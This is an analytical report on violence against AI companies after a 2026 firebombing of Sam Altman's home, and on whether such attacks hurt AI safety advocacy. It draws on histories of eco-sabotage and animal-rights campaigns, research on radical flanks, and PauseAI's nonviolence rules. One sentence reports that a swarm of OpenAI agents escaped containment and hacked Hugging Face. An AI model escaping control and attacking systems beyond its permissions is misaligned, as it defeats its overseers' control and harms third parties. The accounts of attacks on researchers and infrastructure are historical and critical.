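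The damage estimates are just as unreliable. In Operation Backfire, federal investigators broke up an Oregon cell known as the Family. The reference publisher EBSCO puts the damage from the crimes in that case, committed between 1996 and 2001, at about $48 million. That is more than the FBI's 2002 nationwide estimate for both fronts over almost the same period. *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States*, a report from the terrorism research center START, cites a senator's figure of more than $110 million for roughly 1995 to 2005.

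Prosecutors first indicted 11 people in the Backfire case and had indicted 17 by 2010. So fewer than 20 people may have done a large share of all the damage. One suspect, Joe Dibee, stayed free for 12 years until Cuban authorities detained him in August 2018, according to The Intercept's *The Green Scare* (2019). Another, Chelsea Gerlach, pleaded guilty and said she had acted out of despair at the state of the environment but had since realized that the firebombings "did more harm than good".

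The fires closed a few businesses for good, including a horse slaughterhouse in Oregon that burned in 1997. But Vail rebuilt and finished the expansion the arsonists had wanted to stop. In 2001 the Family burned a horticulture center at the University of Washington because it suspected a scientist there of genetically engineering trees. The fire also destroyed other people's work on endangered plants.

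The crimes badly harmed the cause. The FBI ranked the movement as its top domestic terrorism threat although, as The Intercept notes, it had never killed anyone. At the 2005 hearing, some Democratic senators warned against putting the same label on every environmental and animal rights organization, according to The Independent's *Eco-militants are greatest terrorist threat, warns FBI*. They evidently thought that lawful groups might be blamed for the arsonists' crimes. Lewis also asked for a broader federal law on attacks against animal businesses, and Congress passed one the next year.

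### Campaigns against animal researchers

Animal rights extremists provide the closest parallel to the threats AI researchers now face, because they targeted scientists and executives by name and went to their homes. Attacks on research are as old as the Animal Liberation Front (ALF). Ronnie Lee, an ALF founder, was one of two men imprisoned in 1975 for firebombing a British research center that operated on live animals, according to the encyclopedia article *Eco-Terrorism*.

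Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. It pressured the company's banks, insurers and suppliers, many of which gave in because they had little to lose by dropping one customer. Some of its supporters turned to violence, and in 2001 three masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director outside his home. Lewis reported that in the United States the FBI was seeing explosive devices and personal threats to employees, as well as vandalism and harassing phone calls.

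University scientists in California were the next targets. In 2006 someone trying to firebomb a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), left the device at her elderly neighbor's door by mistake, and it didn't go off. Later that summer Dario Ringach, another UCLA scientist, gave up his research on monkeys and asked activists to leave his family alone. In 2008 someone firebombed the Santa Cruz home of the biologist David Feldheim, who escaped from upstairs with his wife and children. The attack on Feldheim's home is probably the closest precedent for the attack on Sam Altman's house.

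Intimidation worked against some targets. Cambridge University dropped its plan for a primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. A family in Staffordshire stopped breeding guinea pigs for research after extremists stole a relative's body from her grave. But Huntingdon Life Sciences survived, Oxford University finished its own laboratory, and the number of animal procedures in Great Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 4.1 million in 2013. Meanwhile, lawful campaigners persuaded Parliament to ban fur farming in England and Wales in 2000.

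British courts sent leaders of Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign against animal testing, to prison for up to 11 years. An American jury convicted six SHAC organizers in 2006, largely over a website that published employees' personal details and encouraged people to harass them. The attacks also gave researchers a reason to speak up. Most scientists had kept quiet about animal research for years, but its supporters marched in Oxford in 2006 and at UCLA in 2009.

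### Vulkangruppe and the attacks on Tesla

The Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, is a German anarchist network that attacks infrastructure. In March 2024 it cut off power to Tesla's factory outside Berlin, which stopped production for about a week. Its complaints about Tesla concerned capitalism, working conditions, the environment and surveillance. Abrams reports that it also called Elon Musk a "techno-fascist".

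In February 2024 most residents who took part in a non-binding vote rejected Tesla's plan to expand its factory. The council approved a smaller version in May anyway, which disappointed the factory's lawful opponents. But the Vulkangruppe had been setting fires since 2011, long before Tesla came to Germany, so the case supports the theory of blocked politics less than it seems to.

In January 2026 the group cut off electricity to more than 45,000 homes, 2,200 businesses and four hospitals in Berlin, according to HSToday. The blackout mostly hurt Berliners who had no say in what the group opposes. HSToday estimates the group's total economic damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, but Tesla is still making cars there.

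In 2025, people in the United States burned Tesla cars, chargers and showrooms to protest Musk's role in cutting the federal government. They had no organization or shared doctrine. People had many peaceful ways to protest, and a campaign called Tesla Takedown picketed showrooms while rejecting vandalism. Tesla delivered 13% fewer cars in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before, and Musk left the government at the end of May. But a boycott was under way, and Tesla was switching its factories to a new version of its best-selling car, so nobody can say how much the fires contributed. The fires allowed the Trump administration to talk about terrorism and bring charges that carried up to 20 years in prison.

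### The movement against nuclear weapons and power

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto on nuclear weapons that asked whether humanity would "put an end to the human race" or renounce war. Millions of people came to share that fear over the next three decades. They had many obvious targets, including weapons laboratories, reactor builders and well-known physicists. Yet the anti-nuclear movement stayed mostly peaceful, apart from some destruction of property, according to Exame's summary of McCabe's CSIS study.

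Anti-nuclear groups worked hard to keep their movement nonviolent. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people who had trained in nonviolence and then occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The alliance that organized the protest later split over whether cutting a fence counted as violence. In 1980 eight Christian pacifists hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads at a Pennsylvania factory and waited for the police. Similar "Plowshares" actions have continued since. They are sabotage by the definition used here, but the participants normally stay to be arrested, and they haven't moved on to attacking people.

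A few opponents of nuclear plants used violence. In 1982 a Swiss activist who later became a Green politician fired rockets at an unfinished French reactor, which opened anyway. Between 1978 and 1982 the Basque separatist group ETA killed workers and then two senior engineers from a nuclear plant at Lemóniz, in Spain. The owner stopped work, and in 1984 the government permanently halted the project.

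ETA's killings are the attacks described here that an advocate of violence could most plausibly call a success. But the government decision that froze Lemóniz also froze reactors at two other sites that ETA had not attacked, partly because Spain's electricity companies were deep in debt. Lemóniz might well have been stopped without the killings, which also did nothing to stop reactors a short drive away in France.

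The peaceful movement against nuclear weapons got a good deal of what it wanted, though historians disagree about how much credit it deserves. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and in 1987 the Americans and Soviets agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80% from its peak in the 1980s, but there is no sign of the abolition that many marchers wanted.

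| Movement | What people feared | Did its doctrine allow property damage? | Were peaceful channels open? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Lost wages and skilled work | Yes, it was the main tactic | Mostly not | Troops and hangings; mechanization continued |
| Kaczynski, 1978–1995 | Loss of freedom to a technological system | Yes, and killing | Yes | Life in prison; industry unaffected |
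| ITS, from 2011 | Nanotechnology, then civilization itself | Yes, and killing | Yes | Disowned by other extremists; research continued |
| ALF and ELF, mainly 1980s–2000s | Animal suffering and environmental collapse | Yes, with a rule against harming anyone | Yes | Long prison terms; a few businesses closed |
| Campaigns against animal researchers | Animal suffering | Yes for the ALF; other groups also backed violence | Yes | Some projects closed; organizers in prison; research grew |
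| Vulkangruppe, from 2011 | Capitalism, surveillance and environmental harm | Yes | Yes, though a local vote went unheeded | Still active in January 2026; Tesla still producing |
| Attacks on Tesla in the US, 2025 | Musk's political power | No shared doctrine | Yes | Federal charges; effect on sales unclear |
| Anti-nuclear movement, from the 1940s | Human extinction, accidents and radiation | Mostly not; some groups allowed it openly | Mostly | Treaties and canceled reactors, but no abolition |

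In these cases, the movements that feared greater harm were not consistently more violent. Men worried about their wages killed a mill owner, whereas fear of human extinction led mostly to marches. So few cases can't prove that extinction warnings are safe, but they do count against the idea that higher stakes more or less automatically produce more violence.

A lack of lawful political options doesn't explain well which movements turned violent either, since most of the violent groups lived in democracies. It may have more effect on how many people join in. The Luddites, who had the fewest lawful options, had the support of whole districts, whereas fewer than 20 people carried out the Family's crimes and Kaczynski acted alone.

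### Whether sabotage leads to violence against people

Malm's case for sabotage depends on a movement being able to attack property without going on to attack people. The ELF is the best evidence that one can. In 2002, after a fire at a Forest Service laboratory in Pennsylvania, people writing in its name announced that they would "no longer hesitate to pick up the gun". Lewis warned in 2005 that the extremists' long record of avoiding violence against people seemed to be changing. He quoted one who said that force against a person who regularly kills thousands of animals is morally justifiable if nothing else will stop him. Critics fear that people will draw nearly the same argument from extinction warnings. Yet no ELF shooting followed, and the arrests in the Backfire case began in December 2005.

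The lack of deaths could be partly luck, since even a fire in an empty building can kill a firefighter. If 189 attacks kill nobody, the true chance of a death in each one could still be as high as 1.6%, or about one in 63. Someone planning a single fire might accept that risk, but at that rate a movement that sets hundreds should expect to kill somebody eventually.

The names of the groups also make the rule against harming people look stronger than it was. Because anyone who followed the guidelines belonged to the ALF, a person who wanted to hurt someone could use another name. Activists using two such names, the Animal Rights Militia and the Justice Department, endorsed violence against individuals, though HSToday connects neither name with any deaths. In 1990 a bomb under a scientist's car in Bristol badly injured a baby in a passing stroller. One of the men who beat Huntingdon's managing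 director also went to prison for planting firebombs under vehicles.

The South African case that Exame reports from CSIS also suggests that sabotage can escalate into killing. After police shot demonstrators at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the African National Congress, some of its members formed an armed wing that began with sabotage in 1961. At first it tried to avoid killing anyone, but in 1983 its car bomb in Pretoria killed 19 people, including two of the bombers. However, the armed wing was fighting a violent state, whose own killings probably did more to cause the escalation than the early sabotage did.

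Kaczynski's journals show that he had wanted to kill people since the 1960s, and his sabotage and his bombs both came from that hatred. People sometimes cite him as another example of sabotage leading to violence, because he wrecked logging equipment and vacation cabins near his home in Montana before he posted his first bomb.

Sabotage sometimes leads to attacks on people, and the risk seems to depend on how a group carries it out. The Plowshares pacifists act openly and accept arrest, which discourages anyone who wants to kill without being caught. The Luddites and the animal rights extremists acted in secret and already had particular owners or scientists in mind. An arsonist who chooses a scientist's house has come very close to attacking the scientist, even if his guidelines forbid harming people.

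Whether attackers belong to a group may also affect what they target. In September 2025 the risk analysis firm RANE predicted that small anti-AI cells would have some interest in avoiding deaths and would be more likely to attack property, while lone actors would have fewer inhibitions about attacking people. It also predicted that someone would eventually attempt an assassination over the target's association with AI. If the charges against Daniel Moreno-Gama are true, he made such an attempt seven months later.

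But his alleged attack isn't a case of sabotage escalating. The Soufan Center contrasts the shots and the firebomb of April 2026 with the tactics of activists who put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis to stop them. Nobody has connected these activists to either attack.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Attackers opposed to AI would have visible targets, as earlier movements did. The Counter Extremism Project notes that data centers give people something physical to attack in an otherwise intangible system. The heads of the leading AI companies are more famous than any animal researcher was. SHAC's method would also work on the banks, insurers and builders that data centers rely on, because most of them could easily drop one customer.

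The range of targets could also grow. The ELF moved from logging to genetically modified crops, and Lewis found that it also attacked SUV dealers and home builders. Veilleux-Lepage expects the same pattern to reach data centers. A campaign that began by opposing superintelligence might end up attacking the office of a company that merely uses a chatbot, much as Kaczynski bombed the owner of a computer store.

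People who expect superintelligence within a few years also have a deadline, which the Luddites and the animal rights movement lacked. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging, because the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has shown the danger as a clock minutes from midnight since 1947 and its readers haven't turned to violence. But a nuclear war might never come, whereas some people who warn of extinction say AI will certainly kill everyone if companies keep building it, which gives anyone who believes them a stronger reason to act quickly.

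Three differences make the comparison with the ELF much weaker. The first is organization. CSIS found nobody directing the April attackers, and there is no known equivalent of the Family, so there should be fewer attacks and less damage. But the few attackers may be no easier to catch. Investigators caught members of the Family with the help of one who wore a hidden microphone. A man acting alone has no accomplice to betray him, and Kaczynski avoided capture for 17 years.

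The movements also differ in doctrine. The ELF told its supporters that arson was right, and its press office published their claims of responsibility. The main pause groups reject violence, and PauseAI rejects even peaceful lawbreaking. These groups would publicly condemn anyone who burned down a data center for them. A lone attacker would therefore lack the approval that ELF arsonists could count on from their movement, but can still find praise from strangers online.

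The last difference is that powerful insiders share the fear. The heads of the leading AI companies have signed a statement saying that AI might end the world, while no timber executive signed one like it about logging. The nuclear movement is a better parallel here, since scientists who had built the bomb were among the first to campaign for controls on it. These scientists were allies to worried citizens and had access to governments, which made it harder to claim that nobody in power was listening.

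Veilleux-Lepage warns that a disenchanted AI researcher could come to feel that the work is wrong and act on that feeling from inside the company. Such a person could do far more damage than someone throwing a bottle at a gate, and would get past most of the guards that companies have hired since April. No such case is known in AI, and nuclear history suggests a milder outcome. In 1944, Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project once he knew that Germany wasn't making a bomb. He spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

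## Would violence discredit AI safety advocacy?

An attack on an AI company could harm AI safety advocacy in several ways, any of which could happen without the others. Voters who hear about a firebombing may decide that anyone who fears extinction from AI is dangerous, and stop supporting AI regulation. Lawmakers may avoid safety groups even if voters haven't changed their minds, because a friendly meeting could look terrible after another attack. Researchers may keep quiet, either because they don't want a stranger to act on their fears or because it's risky to say in public that they are building something that could kill people. Donors may move their money to a less controversial cause. Staff at AI companies may treat critics as a security problem and stop talking to them.

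Nearly all the research measures public opinion, because surveys are cheap. A poll could find no change in public opinion after an attack even if congressional offices had stopped returning advocates' calls.

### How radicals could help or hurt moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect that a movement's radicals have on its moderates. Radicals help if they make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and hurt if people lump the two together.

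Haines studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), which favors disruptive protest, his results support the positive effect. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* says that Haines found an influx of money from white donors to moderate Black organizations, rather than a "white backlash." Because the radicalism of those years included riots, this is one of the few findings that suggest even a violent flank can benefit moderates.

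This evidence is only about money, though. The moderates had also just won major civil rights laws, and that success may have attracted donors. The causation could even run the other way. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that groups sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is getting all the attention and support.

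### Experiments on disruption and vandalism

Randomized experiments avoid this problem. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The protests studied supported left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the extreme ones involved acts such as blocking highways and vandalizing property.

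Participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. They thought the actions were immoral, felt less connection to the protesters and identified with them less. In five of the six experiments, this reaction also reduced support for the movement's central cause. Feinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the same actions can also put pressure on institutions and get a movement noticed, which creates the dilemma in the paper's title.

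Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg then joined Brent Simpson to test how one group's radical tactics affect support for a separate, moderate group in the same movement. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others read that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Support for the second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the radical tactics, and 5.01 among the others.

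The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, concerned climate change. This time the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from about 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from about 49 to 53. Support for climate policy didn't fall.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the radicals themselves still lost support. In the animal rights experiment they lost nearly a point, about four times what the moderates gained. Both gains for the moderates were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation.

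Only radical tactics reliably produced the benefit. A radical goal, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year, had almost no effect on how people saw the moderates. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look moderate.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored a positive effect. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encourages comparison, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were one organization. Simpson and colleagues expect that opponents who succeed in linking the groups could cancel the benefit or turn it into a loss.

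Other studies have had mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists, for joining the climate movement and for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme actions reduced support more, and a moderate group gained nothing. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports that the presence of radicals helped moderates in a British experiment with 485 people about a university's catering. In an American experiment with 455 people about fracking, the only effect was lower support for the radicals.

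Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint put people off the activists, but the researchers found no sign of damage to the wider climate movement.

People who use extreme tactics lose support fairly consistently, while moderates gain only a little support, and not always. Whether the cause itself suffers is still in dispute.

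Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) tested the effect in a real protest in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and supported it more.

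But the study had no comparison group of Britons who had missed the protest, and the UN climate summit in Egypt was going on at the same time. Someone who began following climate news because of the summit could have learned about both organizations. The M25 protest also disrupted traffic without violence, so even a perfect study of it would not show how people react to a firebombing.

### Riots and armed campaigns

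The most relevant American research on violence is Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protest in the 1960s. Wasow, a political scientist, compared presidential votes in counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with votes in similar counties farther away. In mostly white counties, being near nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while being near violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, so the violence apparently hurt the protesters' political allies.

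The violence may have happened in places that were turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate its effect. In April 1968, 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. Rain keeps people indoors, and it has no obvious connection to how a county will vote seven months later. Counties with less rain in the week after the killing had more violence nearby, and the violence seems to have lowered the Democratic vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in the whitest counties. Rain earlier or later that month, when there were few protests, made no significant difference to the vote.

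Wasow then simulated the 1968 election without those 137 protests, assuming that each had lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby counties by only about two points. Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. This was one very close election, but it shows how a small shift in opinion can change who becomes president.

News coverage is the likely explanation. Peaceful protests led newspapers to write about rights, even when the police attacked the protesters, while violence by protesters led to stories about riots.

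It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Blei, writing for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, that racial politics has changed greatly since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than today's. Enos also has contrary evidence. He and two colleagues found that local voters became more liberal on some ballot measures about education after the 1992 Los Angeles riots.

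Haines and Wasow studied some of the same riots and reached conclusions that seem contradictory. Both could be right, since foundations and voters can react to a riot in opposite ways. An attack on an AI company might likewise bring PauseAI new donors while its allies lose votes.

The evidence usually cited for Yudkowsky's claim that violence is worse at achieving political goals comes from political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones.

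The main criticism is about which campaigns the data includes and how it classifies them. A nonviolent campaign had to become large to be counted, so peaceful efforts that failed early are probably missing. If 53 of 100 recorded campaigns succeeded but another 50 failed unnoticed, the true success rate would be 35%. Small armed uprisings go unrecorded too, but probably less often, because shootings tend to make the news. Critics also point out that many of the "nonviolent" campaigns included riots and stone-throwing. And rebels may take up arms mostly where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

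Even if the figures are exactly right, they may not apply to AI safety advocacy, because the violent campaigns were mostly insurgencies and civil wars. An attack by one man with a bottle of kerosene is not part of an insurgency, and the pause movement wants a treaty rather than a new government.

| Research | Tactics | Disruption or violence? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haines | Civil rights militancy, including riots | Both, not separated | More money for moderate groups |
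| Feinberg and colleagues | Blocked highways, vandalism | Disruption and property damage | Less support for the movement |
| Simpson and colleagues | Blockades, property damage, stones thrown at cars | Mostly disruption and property damage, some violence | Small gain for a separate moderate group |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Blocking a motorway | Disruption | More support for a moderate group |
| Wasow | Peaceful protests and riots | Both, compared | Peaceful protest gained votes for allies; violence lost them |
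| Chenoweth and Stephan | Mass protest and armed rebellion | Both, compared | 53% success against 26% |

Results about disruption don't transfer to violence, and none of these studies is about a lone actor who attacks an executive at home. A driver stuck behind a blockade may be furious and still think the protesters have a point, whereas a firebomb at a family's house makes people afraid. Just Stop Oil also had spokespeople who explained its actions on television.

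### Whether the San Francisco attacker is a flank

Simpson and colleagues define a radical flank as a distinct activist group. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the San Francisco attacks, apparently belonged to no group, so people had no radical organization to compare PauseAI with. Instead, they heard him linked to PauseAI itself, because he had posted on its server. On April 12, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) called him "likely a Pause AI follower". The article later added PauseAI's reply that he was not one of its activists. Readers who saw only the earlier version would have associated PauseAI, the moderate group, with the attack.

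Hostile writers drew the connection much more widely. Dossier said the movement had "spawned a new wave of political violence" and named Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which pays for research and lobbying, among those responsible. An attack can therefore threaten a cause's funding even if the attacker had no connection to the funder.

Reporters sometimes treated the groups as one without meaning any harm. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it’s starting to turn violent*, covered both general discontent with AI and the firebombing. Mauro Lubrano told Fortune (2026) that it is easy to conflate people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it.

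Campaigners can also strengthen the association with violence. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told The Straits Times that violence wouldn't help, but she also hoped the attack would be an "icebreaking moment" that got everyone to listen to the public. She was probably just trying to find some good in a bad week. But Yudkowsky warned that a society has good reason to penalize a faction that seems to benefit from violence, and his opponents can now quote her remark as an example.

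Opponents may have produced some radical-sounding material themselves. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links its sister organization to two X accounts, one that mocks "doomers" and one that pretends to be a doomer. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the pretend doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that people associated with the super PAC later blamed that sort of language for the attacks.

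Part of the evidence for the link is that the two accounts began posting about AI on the same day. Johnston runs an industry watchdog, so he isn't neutral. But if he and Lorenz are right, someone paid to make the cause look violent, which suggests that at least one professional thought an association with violence would hurt it.

### How politicians and companies used the attack

Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026) reports that technology leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley, including Dean Ball and Chris Lehane, quickly blamed anti-AI rhetoric for the attacks. OpenAI's official statement was much more careful. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it said there was no place for violence against anyone, regardless of which AI lab they work at or which "side of the debate they belong to".

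The attack also prompted discussion of complaints about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) covered the fire and then turned to lost jobs, mental health, military uses and lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. This doesn't fit Wasow's theory of how newspapers cover violence, although one article is weak evidence.

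By the autumn, opponents of regulation were mostly making other arguments. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, on the danger of new AI laws. He predicts "a surveillance and censorship state" and doesn't mention the firebombing in the quoted remarks. Leading the Future also had limited use for the attack. Its strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), was to run ads about the economy and immigration that often didn't mention AI.

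### Polls and laws after April

Before the attack, a Pew survey found that 58% of American adults worried the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. No pollster seems to have repeated that question since April, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison.

The available polls show no sign of a collapse in support. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a national poll from autumn 2026 in which nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after hearing about the risk of losing to China. However, voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

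Lawmakers became easier to reach as well. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle to get their attention. In the autumn he arranged to see one member of Congress in Washington, and about six came by. Some of them asked how much time was left.

Safety measures went ahead too. Illinois enacted SB 315, an AI safety law, in July, three months after the firebombing. That month, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed letting the Homeland Security secretary order AI products shut down. Senate leaders of both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that relies on Reuters for much of this, reports that Democrats planned a wave of AI bills after winning the November midterms. Michigan elected a senator, Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a pause in frontier AI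 development.

Some researchers spoke more openly than before. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message got more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete. Robert O'Callahan left Google because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Both men spoke as they quit, and Mowshowitz writes that companies discourage current employees from discussing the subject, mainly through social pressure. We can't tell from these cases whether the attack frightened other researchers into silence.

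Donors don't seem to have stopped funding the political side of AI safety. Anthropic had pledged $20 million in February to Public First, a super PAC that supports stricter rules. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that by October another group, Guardrails Alliance, was campaigning against Leading the Future, which was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. The attack put PauseAI and Stop AI in a much more awkward position, but there are no comparable public figures on donations to them.

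Trust between AI companies and their critics is the hardest to measure. According to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*, Jason Wolfe, the OpenAI researcher who objected to Lehane's remarks, wrote that the company should earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight.

But five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". The same month, someone who had applied for a job there under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that executives were reconsidering their security and how they talk about their products. If they say less about the dangers as a result, critics will lose some of the most useful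 statements they can quote.

### Why success doesn't prove the attack did no harm

The firebombing may still have harmed the cause. The right comparison is with a 2026 in which nobody attacked Altman's home, and much bigger events that year could have masked the harm. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Mowshowitz credits that incident and Coxon's resignation for the change in opinion. Shor found that the issue's importance to voters rose as much in one week in September as in the whole previous year.

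Suppose those events would have raised support for slowing AI from 70% to 82%, but the attack lowered it by three points. Polls would show a rise from 70% to 79%, and nobody would see the three-point loss. Similarly, a bill can lose several votes because of an attack and still pass.

Public opinion was also shifting before April. In *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*, Karpf quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who observed that spring that AI was rising in importance to American voters faster than any other issue. Such a trend is likely to continue after one failed attack, even if the attack speeds or slows it.

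Ordinary polls can't detect an effect this small. Two surveys of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points through chance alone. A pollster would need about 4,300 people in each survey to reliably detect a fall from 58% to 55%.

A better comparison would be possible if a polling company happened to be interviewing people in the second week of April. It could compare people interviewed just before the firebombing with those interviewed just after. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, and the events involving Hugging Face and Coxon were still months away. This would show only the immediate effect, which might later fade or grow.

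An experiment could distinguish the effect of the attack itself from the effect of its association with campaigners. Researchers could give some people a news report of the firebombing, others the same report with the detail that the accused man had posted on PauseAI's server, and others an unrelated article. If only the version that mentions PauseAI reduced support for regulation, the association would be causing most of the harm, and campaigners would have good reason to quickly correct reporters' errors about it.

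To gauge lawmakers' reactions, safety groups could publish how many meetings they requested and got in the months around April, and compare the figures with those of groups that campaign on a different AI issue, such as children's use of chatbots. Researchers could also compare how many co-sponsors AI safety bills and other technology bills in the same legislatures gained or lost in the weeks after the attack. A drop for AI safety alone would suggest that the attack reduced its political support.

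### If someone is killed

The April attacks killed nobody, so they are a poor guide to how the public would react to a death. The experiments don't help much either, because their hypothetical activists did nothing worse than throw stones and advocate violence. If support keeps falling as tactics get more extreme, as the climate preprint found, a killing should reduce it more than anything these researchers tested. A murder might also make a group that circulates petitions look even milder by comparison. But opponents would try much harder to connect that group with the killer, and Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to disappear when opponents do that.

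A killing would also stay in the news longer. The failed firebombing dropped out of the debate within months, but a murder trial would repeatedly bring a killing back into the news, with a grieving family in the courtroom. Congress would be under pressure to act, and the law it passed after years of attacks on animal businesses is an obvious model. Such a law could restrict protest outside AI companies even if the public still wanted AI regulated.

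People celebrated Brian Thompson's killing online, which is a reason for caution about these predictions. His death also set off a public argument about insurers refusing to pay for treatment. The killing of a rich and unpopular AI executive might get a similar reception. But an attack could just as easily kill a security guard or a child in the executive's home, and hardly anyone would celebrate that.

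Researchers and companies would probably react more strongly than voters. Intimidation was enough to make Dario Ringach give up his research on monkeys. After a murder, an AI researcher with doubts might leave quietly instead of posting a warning under his own name. Companies might take staff names off papers and stop inviting critics to visit, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the systems are safe.

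Whether violence would discredit AI safety advocacy depends a lot on the attacker's motive, and on whether people noticed it. If someone angry about a data center shot a councilman, local opponents of data centers would deserve scrutiny, but PauseAI would have no more connection to the crime than anyone else. Headlines about "anti-AI violence" would probably lead readers to blame both.

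## How advocacy groups try to prevent violence

PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, and both had rules against it at the time of the attack on Sam Altman's home, though PauseAI's are far more detailed. The man accused of the attack had posted on both groups' servers. Five months before the attack, Stop AI reported one of its own founders to the police.

### The rules as written

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest promises to follow the eight rules in the group's *Protesters Code of Conduct*. Protesters may not be physically or verbally aggressive, or provoke anyone else to be. They must obey the law and immediately report threatening behavior to the organizers or the police. The last rule, "Action over doom", is to concentrate on solutions. This may improve safety as well as morale, if people who see no lawful remedy are the most likely to consider breaking the law.

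PauseAI also counts property damage as violence, though many protest movements argue about whether it is. Activists who follow Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Code* promise no violence, "physical or verbal", and no weapons. But in 2021 some of the group's members broke windows at Barclays' London headquarters and considered this nonviolent. A PauseAI protester who did the same would break PauseAI's rules against both violence and lawbreaking.

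PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, adds stricter rules, which it described in a statement after the threat reported in WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers check protest signs and reject some, such as those showing blood, and they ban figures of speech that could sound like threats. One volunteer's job is to keep the sidewalk clear.

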